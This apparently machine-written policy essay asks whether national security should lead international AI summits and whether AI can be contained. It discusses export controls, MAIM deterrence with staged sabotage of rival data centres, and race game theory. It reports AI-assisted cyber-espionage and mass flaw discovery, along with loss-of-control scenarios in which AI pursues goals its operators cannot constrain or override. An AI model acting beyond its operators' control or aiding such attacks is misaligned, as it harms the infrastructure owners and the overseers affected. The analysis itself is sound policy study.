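# Should national security lead international AI summits, and can an emerging technology be contained?

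## What the AI summits are and what the dispute is about

In June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two artificial intelligence (AI) models from the American company Anthropic. Days later the Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies met at Evian in France, where European leaders asked the United States to share access, as The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reported.

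That request reflects a disagreement about what governments should discuss when they meet over AI. Some see the technology mainly as a source of power or danger for their own state. Others focus on dangers that every country faces, or on poorer countries' wish to get access to the technology at all. Much of the dispute depends on a factual question, which is how long a country can keep a powerful technology from its rivals, if it can at all. If it can do so for many years, it gives up a real advantage by sharing what it knows at an international meeting. If it can do so for only a few months, it gives up little by sharing, and may lose customers and allies for nothing by refusing.

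### The summits and the other forums

The AI summits are a series of international conferences that the British government began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Later summits were held in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The series has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. Each host picks the theme, and the official name has changed from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

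The summits began at Bletchley with a narrow focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the worst things they might do. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a 2025 commentary by the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defence think tank RUSI, sets out the founders' aims. They wanted a firmer science of frontier risk, a place for companies to present and improve their safety plans, and the beginnings of cooperation on cross-border risks. Bletchley could leave the wider social questions to the United Nations, the G20 and the OECD (a body of mostly rich market economies), which were already dealing with them. France then widened the subject to innovation and investment. Geneva may be more modest than New Delhi, which drew more than twenty heads of state. It has a budget of about 6 million francs and, to save money, will not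 include a meeting of heads of state and government, according to *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027*, a report in the Swiss newspaper Blick.

Three other settings matter for the dispute, and people often run them together with the summits.

The G7 is much older and much smaller, and its leaders discuss wars, trade and energy as well as AI. China is not a member. At Evian, the heads of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, joined the leaders for a working session. The G7 Research Group, a team of scholars in Toronto, records this as a first. The session covered access to frontier models and the danger of cyberterrorism.

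The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is at the other extreme of membership. Its founding text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), opens it to governments and "all relevant stakeholders". It meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. The resolution also created a scientific panel of 40 experts, with no more than two from any one country or institution, to write an annual report for the Dialogue, and it confines both bodies to the non-military domain. Each session produces a summary by two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, so no delegation has to sign anything, though the co-chairs of the second Dialogue must also consult governments on "common understandings". The first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries, according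 to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The next is due in New York in May 2027.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have also met directly, in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. A fourth meeting was expected at the G20 in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In September they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI, not for some future machine.) The two leaders can also discuss military uses of AI, which the UN Dialogue has to leave out. After the Shenzhen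 meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The AI summits have brought the United States and China to the same meetings, along with companies and dozens of smaller states. The summits have no fixed subject, which makes them the natural place for a dispute over what they should cover.

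### Three framings

A *national security framing* treats AI mainly as a source of advantage or danger to a particular state, so defence and intelligence concerns set the agenda. The typical agenda item concerns who may use the strongest models. At Evian it was the "trusted partners" scheme, which would give chosen countries or companies outside the United States access to advanced American models. According to *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, a Reuters report in Japan Today, the scheme is meant to strengthen cyber defences against rivals like China.

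A *shared-risk framing* treats AI dangers as common to all countries, so its agenda is joint evidence, testing and warning. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent described one such item a week before Shenzhen, under which the two governments would exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and alert each other directly to serious incidents.

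Under a *development framing*, the main subject is access to AI and its economic benefits. The UN General Assembly put "capacity gaps" on the Dialogue's list of topics, which in practice means helping developing countries with high-performance computing and the skills to use it. According to CADE, some participants at the first session went further and wanted poorer countries to be able to build and govern AI as well as use it.

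Hardly anyone holds only one of these framings. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, came to Evian to discuss a scheme for trusted allies, and according to The National he argued for it by saying that the potential of the new models should be "available for all countries", which is development language. Switzerland's two priorities for the Geneva summit are prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The first belongs to the development framing and the second is close to shared risk. National security is not a listed priority, although attendees will certainly be thinking about the competition between the states that matter most.

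### Two meanings of "security"

A lot of confusion comes from the word "security," which people use to mean either one state's advantage over another or protection from dangers that threaten both.

Both positions appeared within a few days in September 2026. While his officials were agreeing on the incident channel, Trump told reporters that he did not want to open American AI up to China, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Xi had urged the two countries to use their respective strengths rather than guard against each other, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as cited in The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). Each position suits the leader who took it, because a country that believes it is ahead has more to lose by opening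 up, while one that is behind has more to gain from access.

The incident channel only makes sense under the second meaning. If a model helps a criminal group shut down a power grid, neither government benefits from the other not knowing about it. In his RUSI commentary, Ó hÉigeartaigh bases his hope for cooperation on this point. He argues that no leading country wants terrorists or criminals to turn powerful models against its infrastructure, and that China, the United States and Britain each have far more computer systems to defend than any such group has. That seems right, but a rival's intelligence service can use the same software flaws as a criminal, and a state that reports a flaw gives up its own chance to exploit it. The two meanings therefore conflict in cyber security, and governments that mix them up are not always being careless.

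It still matters which meaning a speaker has in mind, because the two lead to opposite conclusions about a summit. Telling a rival how to test a model for dangerous abilities gives away an advantage under the first meaning, but is an easy way to protect yourself under the second. When Britain declined to sign the Paris statement in 2025, it complained that the text did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security", which fits either meaning. Ó hÉigeartaigh wants a separate process, eventually including China, that focuses tightly on testing frontier models, preventing their misuse and keeping control of them. Describing this as a focus on security risks makes it sound like more of a win for the national security camp than it is.

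### Securitization

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, is the standard account of how a subject comes to count as a security matter. They call this process *securitization*, the political act of presenting an issue as a threat to survival, which justifies exceptional measures and secrecy.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde place public issues on a scale. At one end are matters the state doesn't deal with at all, and in the middle are matters of ordinary politics, where governments make policy, spend money and answer for it. At the far end are securitized matters, where someone in authority has declared that something of great value, such as the state, the nation or the economy, will perish unless the government acts at once, and that the usual rules must give way. They call this declaration a "securitizing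 move". It succeeds only if the relevant audience, such as a parliament, the voters or a circle of officials, accepts it enough to make emergency measures legitimate. In their theory, security is something people do with words, and they don't try to judge whether the threat is real.

They prefer ordinary politics because securitization brings urgency, which cuts debate short, and secrecy, which keeps evidence from people who might dispute it. It also shifts power to whoever speaks for the state, who may have other uses for it at home. They regard securitization as a failure to handle a problem by normal means, and in the long run they would rather see issues return to ordinary politics, which they call "desecuritization". They accept that a state may face an aggressor that leaves it no alternative, and that activists sometimes use the language of survival because nothing else gets attention.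 In such cases they ask only that people recognise securitization as a choice and accept responsibility for it.

The June order has some of the marks, since the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). (Against that, licensing exports is a routine legal power, and the company could and did object in public.)

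Securitization is not the same as the national security framing, because people who worry about shared risks do it too. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and that "it must be avoided at all costs". That is hardly the language of ordinary policy, in which ministers argue about costs.

The RUSI commentary quotes Kyle as saying, "It must be avoided at all costs." He was talking about a threat to humanity's control over its machines, not a threat from a rival state. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde observed that appeals on behalf of all mankind have usually caught on less well than appeals on behalf of a state or nation, because a state has rivals, and rivalry keeps fear alive. If they are right, talk of a common danger from AI will tend to shift towards talk of a dangerous competitor.

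### The vocabulary of containment

AI is a *dual-use technology*, meaning it has both civilian and military or harmful uses. Mythos, for example, finds flaws in computer code, which helps a bank repair its systems but could also help a thief break into them.

*Containment* is any effort to keep a technology from spreading to particular states or people, and *diffusion* is the spread itself. The strictest form of containment is *quarantine*, which bars a whole class of people or countries. The June order was a quarantine because it covered every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

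The usual legal tool is the *export control*, which requires a licence before goods, software or knowledge go to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The rule can apply even when nothing crosses a border. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a note on the June order by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists transfers within a country and transfers to any foreign person anywhere among the acts that needed a licence. An export control is much less useful where there is *foreign availability*, meaning that buyers can get an equivalent product outside the controlling country.

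Containment provides *lead time*, the period when the first holder of a capability has it and rivals do not. In September, according to CBS News, Trump put the American lead over China at a year or more and said that some people put it at two. He did not say how he measured the lead, and its length depends a good deal on whether one compares the best models in laboratories, the best on sale, or how widely each country's firms and armed forces use what they have.

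How a model can spread depends on its form. The *weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run it on suitable computers without asking its maker. A company that keeps the weights to itself and sells access over the internet can cut off a customer within hours, as Anthropic did in June. The maker of an *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone may download, cannot do this because the copies are already on other people's machines. *Distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, does not require the stronger model's weights. A rival needs only to put many questions to the stronger model and collect the answers, and an ordinary customer account may be enough to start. A government trying to contain AI therefore has to decide whether to guard the weights, access to the running model, its outputs, or the specialised chips that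 do the computing, because guarding one may do nothing to protect the others.

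## The case for putting national security first

The case for letting national security lead an AI summit starts from the claim that frontier AI helps attackers and may shift military power between states. On this view, governments act on threats to themselves before they act on common goods, so they break agreements that ignore those threats, usually as soon as keeping them looks dangerous. For its results to last, a summit should therefore start with what the strongest states fear and take up everything else afterwards.

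There is now ample evidence that AI helps attackers. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, describes two cases that Anthropic disclosed. In one, a Chinese state-sponsored group got Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of a spying campaign by itself, against about thirty targets in business and government. Only about four of the intrusions worked. In the other, an early version of Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, the oldest of them 27 years old. Neither case shows that AI has changed the military balance between states, so that part of the argument is still a forecast.

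### Superintelligence Strategy

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They see three dangers to a state as AI develops towards that level: a rival may use AI to dominate it, terrorists may use AI to build weapons, and people may lose control of the AI.

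Supporters of putting national security first think AI often favours attackers. Operators of power grids and water systems leave software unpatched for years, sometimes decades, and an attacker needs to find only one hole while the defender has to close all of them. A new pathogen can spread faster than anyone can develop a vaccine. These supporters would share a dual-use technology widely if it favours defence, and limit its spread if it favours attack and the harm could be catastrophic.

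"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects a treaty to pause AI development, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger the pause, and without a way to check compliance each side would assume the other was continuing in secret. It also rejects an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, because satellites would easily spot the site and China would not wait quietly for the result. The paper's own strategy combines deterrence between rivals, nonproliferation to "rogue actors" (terrorists and small pariah states) and competitiveness.

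Hendrycks and colleagues begin their argument for deterrence with an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research with no human help. Suppose one system does world-class research at 100 times human speed and its owner runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if this sped up the field only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year. The state that achieved this might gain weapons that cancel its rivals' nuclear deterrents, or it might lose control of the AI. Either outcome would put its rivals in mortal danger, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to wreck the project before it finishes. If every state knows this, none has much reason to start such a project. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the cold war.

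The threats escalate in steps. A rival first spies on the developer, then secretly sabotages training runs, then openly uses cyber weapons against the data centre's cooling or power supply. Missiles come next, followed by attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing incentives states already have, not calling for attacks.

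MAIM is a theory about sabotage, but it depends on a good deal of diplomacy. Each side has to know what steps the other would take, so that it does not mistake a cyberattack for the start of a war. Governments would agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972, and would put the largest ones far from cities. They would also accept inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs a consumer chatbot. A more speculative idea is to have an AI inspector examine the code on site and report only whether the project keeps to the rules. This agenda suits talks between two governments, or a handful, and their intelligence officials better than a summit's plenary session.

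Nonproliferation requires more countries to cooperate. The best-known security-first strategy, by Hendrycks and colleagues, would have sellers of advanced chips record every buyer and resale, and would have the chips report roughly where they are. Companies would check the identity of customers who want dangerous biological knowledge, and would guard their model weights against terrorists and their own staff. The strategy doesn't call for guarding the weights against China, the main rival. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that security strong enough to keep out the most capable states would take years and force companies to shed their Chinese researchers, who make up a double-digit percentage of the research staff at most American AI companies.

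*Superintelligence Strategy*'s clearest request to an international meeting is a ban on releasing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist. Nobody can recall weights after release, so one release anywhere would defeat the ban, and every country with a capable laboratory has to take part. China matters most because its leading firms often publish their weights. Hendrycks and colleagues also hope that China will guard its AI chips as carefully as Russia guards its uranium, since neither country wants terrorists to have such materials. This is an awkward request, because their own example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that sends chips on to China. China will not be eager to help enforce a rule that is partly aimed at itself.

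Countries need almost nothing from a summit to become more competitive. They need to secure supplies of drones, make it easier for foreign AI scientists to immigrate, and build chip factories outside Taiwan, which China might invade. Governments can do most of this at home or with allies, and involving a rival would only make it harder. The exception is a crisis hotline with a rival, which might stop a clash between drones from growing into a war.

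Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy ends in cooperation. They imagine a slow intelligence recursion under multilateral supervision, during a period of growth and détente, with the participants negotiating how to share the benefits. In their account, hard security bargaining comes first because it makes this cooperation possible.

### Would threatened sabotage keep the peace?

Criticism has focused mostly on MAIM, especially its *red lines*, the acts that would trigger an attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, as Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A state can therefore approach superintelligence without ever taking a step that clearly justifies a strike.

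In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that a model that gets better at ordinary programming also gets better at AI research, whether or not its developers intend it, and that even they can't predict by how much. Foreign spies would know even less. Inspections would help, but a state is supposed to secure them by threatening sabotage, and it can't target that threat well until it knows what is happening inside its rival's AI projects.

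Governments could misjudge a rival's AI progress in either direction. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and mistaking it for a rush to superintelligence. He also imagines American spies failing to detect a powerful new model design in China. Something like the second error happened in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that had cost much less than its American rivals.

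Sabotaging AI projects could also lead to escalation. Developers who find sabotage in a training run can go back to an earlier saved copy, so Abecassis expects attacks to delay a project without stopping it. A delay is a weak threat to a government that thinks its survival depends on winning, so a rival would have to threaten things outside AI, which is much more dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review suggested the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China would have to weigh that risk before attacking an American data centre. The RAND analyst Michael Mazarr and two colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay from early 2026, Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the other's hundreds of AI sites without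 nuclear weapons.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja (2025), a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, reply that the critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. Rivals would be scared, badly informed and tempted to strike even without a written doctrine, they say, and agreed steps and regular talks would make that less dangerous. They also reject the comparison with MAD, because nuclear deterrence depends on striking back after an attack, while MAIM depends on disabling a project in advance. It therefore matters much less whether a victim can retaliate or prove who was responsible.

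They give one definite example of a red line, a large fleet of AIs designing their successors with no human help. In most projections, they say, such a fleet would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which is long enough to interfere. They add that a red line does not have to be exact. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without saying how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has tested them.

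The point about retaliation seems right, but the cyberattack comparison doesn't help much, because a blackout is immediately obvious and a recursion inside a guarded data centre is not. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on inspection to detect a recursion, and they accept that the more stable forms of MAIM need verification and enforcement. Their deterrence therefore depends on the kind of agreement it was supposed to make possible. They see this as a sequence in which fear leads rivals to negotiate and the negotiations produce inspections. That could happen, but the dangerous period is before the inspections start.

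Some analysts put security first without recommending sabotage of rival AI projects. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one state could seize control. He wants Washington and Beijing to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, monitor each other closely, keep pace and strengthen their societies against misuse. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also from RAND, likewise focus on resilience rather than on winning or slowing the race.

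These proposals both put security first, but they would give a summit opposing agendas. Mazarr wants states to hide, disperse and harden their data centres, while Hendrycks and colleagues want them to promise not to.

### Talking to the rival or shutting it out

In his 2024 essay *The National Insecurity of AI*, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison bases his case on great-power rivalry. He reports that almost all American security experts agree the United States must stay ahead in AI, and he assumes that Xi Jinping wants the same for China. He cites Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, as saying that no great power has ever given up a technology that it feared a rival might use against it.

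Even so, Allison wants the two countries to explore arms control. He argues that the United States and the Soviet Union had reasons to cooperate that didn't depend on trust or goodwill. Each would have liked to be the only nuclear power but preferred a world with two to a world with many, so they had a reason to work together against the spread of the bomb. Each also wanted the other to keep firm control of its own weapons. When the Americans developed electronic locks that only the president could release, they had an interest in the Soviets having something similar.

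Allison also sees limits to the comparison, because governments invented and owned nuclear weapons, while private companies build AI and know the most about it. He called nationalising the companies "sheer fantasy". The June 2026 order showed that Washington can cut off a company's foreign customers without owning the company, but not that it can direct what the company builds. A security deal between governments would therefore still need the companies to take part.

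Dodge and Hochberg consider the same rivalry but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, but AI is a general-purpose capability that nobody can count. The same model might do legal work, write fraudulent emails and help design a protein in one day, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. They call meaningful verification "almost impossible" against a hostile government.

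Proponents of putting national security first expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, as Germany did after Versailles and the Soviet Union did in the cold war, while American courts hold American firms to the rules. China is also behind in the strongest models and the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down. Proponents want the United States to deny chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access, software and talent to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, without asking for those countries' cooperation. They cite estimates that such chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years, and they regard international governance as a distraction at best.

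According to a note at the end of the paper, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section on the current state of AI, working from a conversation with one of the paper's two authors. That section contains most of the paper's discussion of AI, including the argument about verification. The argument could still be right, and others have made a similar one. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses look alike and occur side by side. Inspections intrusive enough to tell them apart would also expose commercial and military secrets.

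A blockade may also be hard to enforce. Dodge and Hochberg list Chinese buyers who got around the existing controls through middlemen and foreign cloud services. If governments cannot track chips closely enough to check a treaty, it is hard to see how they could enforce a blockade. If they can, a treaty that limits chips, rather than uses of AI, becomes easier to check too. A treaty would still need the rival's cooperation, while a blockade needs only that of allies, but this is an argument about China's honesty and has little to do with AI being a general-purpose capability.

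### What the chain of claims supports

If AI helps terrorists or criminals carry out attacks, rival governments have a reason to talk to each other. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks such attacks are the more serious physical danger. If AI let anyone design and release a deadly pathogen, some of the world's eight billion people would do it, and the United States and China would both suffer. He expects the two countries to share an interest in controls, but warns that monitoring would be far harder than in the nuclear case because so much useful biology would need the same tools.

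If AI shifts power between states, that is a reason to deny it to rivals, but how strong a reason depends on the size of the shift. Fearon thinks people exaggerate it. To disarm a nuclear rival, a state would have to find and destroy the rival's submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, in an operation with thousands of uncertain steps and no realistic rehearsal. The rival could also add decoys. North Korea's nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade despite its tiny economy. A long lead in AI would therefore give the United States or China limited power to coerce the other, although Fearon allows that it could matter in a fight over Taiwan.

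Leaders may not see it that way. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, argues that stability depends on what governments believe AI will do, even if they are wrong. A government that wrongly expects a rival to become invincible might still attack. Mueller therefore advises the country in the lead not to oversell the military promise of AI and recommends dialogue with China on reducing risks. Denial does not correct such a fear and may well make it worse.

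The premise that states put their own survival first can support either talks or denial. It explains why Washington would withhold chips from Beijing, but also why it might want Beijing to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. The claim that governments break agreements ignoring their security does not settle the choice either. Hendrycks and colleagues take it as a reason to back agreements with inspections and threats. Dodge and Hochberg need a much stronger claim, that a hostile government will break any agreement that limits it. Allison has a good counterexample in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. President Kennedy predicted 25 to 30 nuclear states by the 1970s, but there are nine today.

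The argument is stronger for security talks between the United States and China, where a new incident channel is a modest start, than for organising a summit of dozens of governments around security. Most of those governments have no frontier project to deter and few chips to guard. A security-led summit would mainly ask them to stop smugglers and keep dangerous weights off the internet, and they would want to know what they got in return.

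## The case for putting shared risks and development first

People who want summits to lead with something other than national security make three independent arguments. Critics of the "AI race" think that treating AI as a contest makes states drop safeguards without becoming any safer. Others point out that rivals would suffer the same disasters, so each needs the other's help to prevent them. Governments that buy AI instead of building it want summits to address access to the technology and the harm it does in their own countries.

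### Does racing make a state safer?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, attacks the belief that a state should win first and regulate later because a month of extra speed adds more to national security than any safety rule could. He calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and finds it among American politicians and AI companies, and in a narrower form in Beijing, where officials dropped a blanket licensing requirement from their draft rules on generative AI in 2023.

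Abiri accepts that states compete, and asks whether dropping safeguards would give them the security they want. Dropping them would do so only if safeguards slow developers enough to matter, the resulting lead lasts, and being first adds more security than rushed deployment removes.

Abiri doubts that a lead in AI can last, because the technology spreads. Computing gets cheaper, so a follower can reach a given level for far less than the leader paid. Companies publish models and research, and researchers take what they know to their next job. Export controls hurt rivals but also push them to do more with fewer chips. The United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and, in 2024, nearly twelve times its private investment. Even so, the gap between the two countries' best chatbots shrank from 9.3 per cent to 1.7 per cent in thirteen months, according to Stanford figures that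 Abiri cites. A state that drops safeguards to get ahead therefore accepts lasting risks for a brief lead, because once its rival catches up, both have the dangerous capability without the safeguards.

Those percentages come from a website where users vote for the answer they prefer, so they are a poor measure of how well a model can break into networks. A short lead can also be valuable. Abiri accepts that a year of superiority might justify the sacrifice if it brought something decisive, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe how it could, if AI systems compressed a decade of research into a year. Short lead times are therefore a good argument against rushing to release this year's models slightly sooner, but they can't settle whether to race for superintelligence. Against that race, Abiri argues instead that nobody could recall or repair a powerful system with the wrong goals after deploying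 it.

His best example of whether rules slow developers comes from China. Regulators held back a chatbot from the search company Baidu for about six months while they finished a security review, and Chinese developers narrowed the gap anyway. His other examples are weaker. Britain's financial regulator cut authorisation times by 40 per cent for firms in a supervised trial scheme, and the American drug regulator cut its median review from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These cases show that regulators can work faster, but not that firms move as fast with a regulator as without one.

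There is also a tension in Abiri's argument, because if AI spreads as quickly as he thinks, American safety rules won't stop a terrorist from downloading a Chinese open-weight model. He answers that countries have to regulate together. But he thinks the race has already weakened the summits, because each great power fears that binding limits would hold it back more than its rival. He notes that the Bletchley declaration's only binding commitment was to meet again.

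The essays in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) are about the language used to describe AI competition. Verity Harding, who led the project at Cambridge and used to run global public policy at DeepMind, calls the arms race idea a self-fulfilling prophecy. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, she argues that leaders who believe in a finish line, without knowing where it is, will refuse to slow down or help anyone else. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, argues that states can get stuck in competitions driven as much by domestic politics as by real need.

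Harding blames two groups for spreading the idea. She told WIRED's Khalili (2026), in *This Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster*, that some people sincerely thought democracies should control a dangerous technology, while opponents of regulation found China a useful bogeyman. She calls competition normal and healthy, but wants governments to cooperate at the same time. She prefers to compare AI with the space race, because diplomacy turned that rivalry into a set of common rules.

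One objection is that the race exists whatever anyone calls it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, restrained only by money and physics. However, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend not to class AI competition as an arms race, because AI has many uses and is not a particular weapon. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

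These claims are more compatible than they seem. American and Chinese companies compete hard over models and customers, and a new metaphor won't stop them. But government leaders would fund a crash programme to build superintelligence only if they decided that they were already in a race, and the way their advisers talk could easily sway that decision.

### Disasters that rivals share

Rendall and colleagues warn that a state in an AI race may fall behind its rival, end up at war, or lose control of the AI it builds. Earlier arms races also risked defeat and war, but loss of control is a new danger, and rivals share it more completely than the other two. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) defines loss of control as AI acting with substantial autonomy towards objectives that its operators can't reliably predict, constrain or override. Its examples are two security incidents from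 the summer of 2026, one at the British government's AI Security Institute and one during an OpenAI model evaluation.

Accidents and attacks by criminals or terrorists cross borders too. A week before Trump went to Beijing in May, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, repeated a warning from two other scholars that a cyberattack on much of Chinese manufacturing could hurt the world as the Covid pandemic did. They also cite a test in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models. Because Kimi is an open model, Americans have a direct interest in Chinese developers knowing how to find and fix such weaknesses. A government that keeps its testing methods secret or refuses to meet the other side loses the help of the people best placed to solve the problem.

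States often refuse anyway, and scholars of international relations explain this with the *security dilemma*. John Herz coined the term in 1950 and Robert Jervis developed it in 1978, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) recounts. When a state arms to protect itself, its neighbour can't be sure the weapons are only for defence, so it arms too. Both have then spent money without becoming safer, but neither will stop alone, and no world government exists to enforce a promise to stop together.

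Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, turned this into a small model of superintelligence. Each of two states chooses to race or to pause. A pause means halting for a time to put safety first, and a state that pauses can still get there first, though its chances are worse against a rival that races. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control, a figure they base on surveys of experts. (Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.)

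Suppose that the two states are equally capable, that a safe win is worth 100 points, and that a safe defeat is worth nothing. Each has an even chance if both make the same choice. At the lower of the model's two settings for technological uncertainty, a state that races against one that pauses wins 82 per cent of the time. If both governments think that losing control is no worse than losing the race, the formula gives these rounded average scores, with A's score first in each box:

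| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 50, 50 | 18, 69 |
| A races | 69, 18 | 43, 43 |

A scores higher by racing whether B pauses (69 rather than 50) or races (43 rather than 18). The same is true for B, so both race and score 43 each, although each would score 50 if both paused. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which the selfish choice is always better for each player but leaves both worse off than if both had cooperated.

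Now suppose that both governments come to believe that losing control would cost each of them 300 points, whichever one caused it:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 50, 50 | −19, 33 |
| A races | 33, −19 | −3, −3 |

If B pauses, A now scores 50 by pausing and 33 by racing, so it pauses. If B races, A still prefers to race, scoring −3 instead of −19. Game theorists call this a *trust dilemma*, in which both states like mutual restraint best but each wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. With these settings, racing is always the better choice if the penalty for losing control is below about 160 points, and pausing is always better if the penalty is above about 890.

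People who put shared risks first want summits to spend their time on joint evidence and testing, because evidence that both rivals believe can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side is willing to hold back if it believes the other will too. Inspections and hotlines can persuade each side that the other is holding back.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reason for racing should be enough to bring about this change. People want to race because they think superintelligence could defeat any army. If that is true, losing control of it would threaten the survival of the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman, like Hendrycks and colleagues, think a rival might attack the project before it is finished. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that a government could accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent a threat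 to its existence.

But one of Katzke and Futerman's own examples shows that even a little doubt about China's restraint could start a race. Suppose America sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If America thinks Chinese domination would be as bad as extinction, building is in its interest. It would hold back only if it were more confident that China would too.

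The shared-fate argument is even weaker in the model from Roussel and colleagues, because one of the two states always ends up with superintelligence. In that model, a government that is equally matched with its rival and fears defeat as much as extinction will race whatever the rival does. The argument therefore depends on leaders fearing a loss of control much more than defeat.

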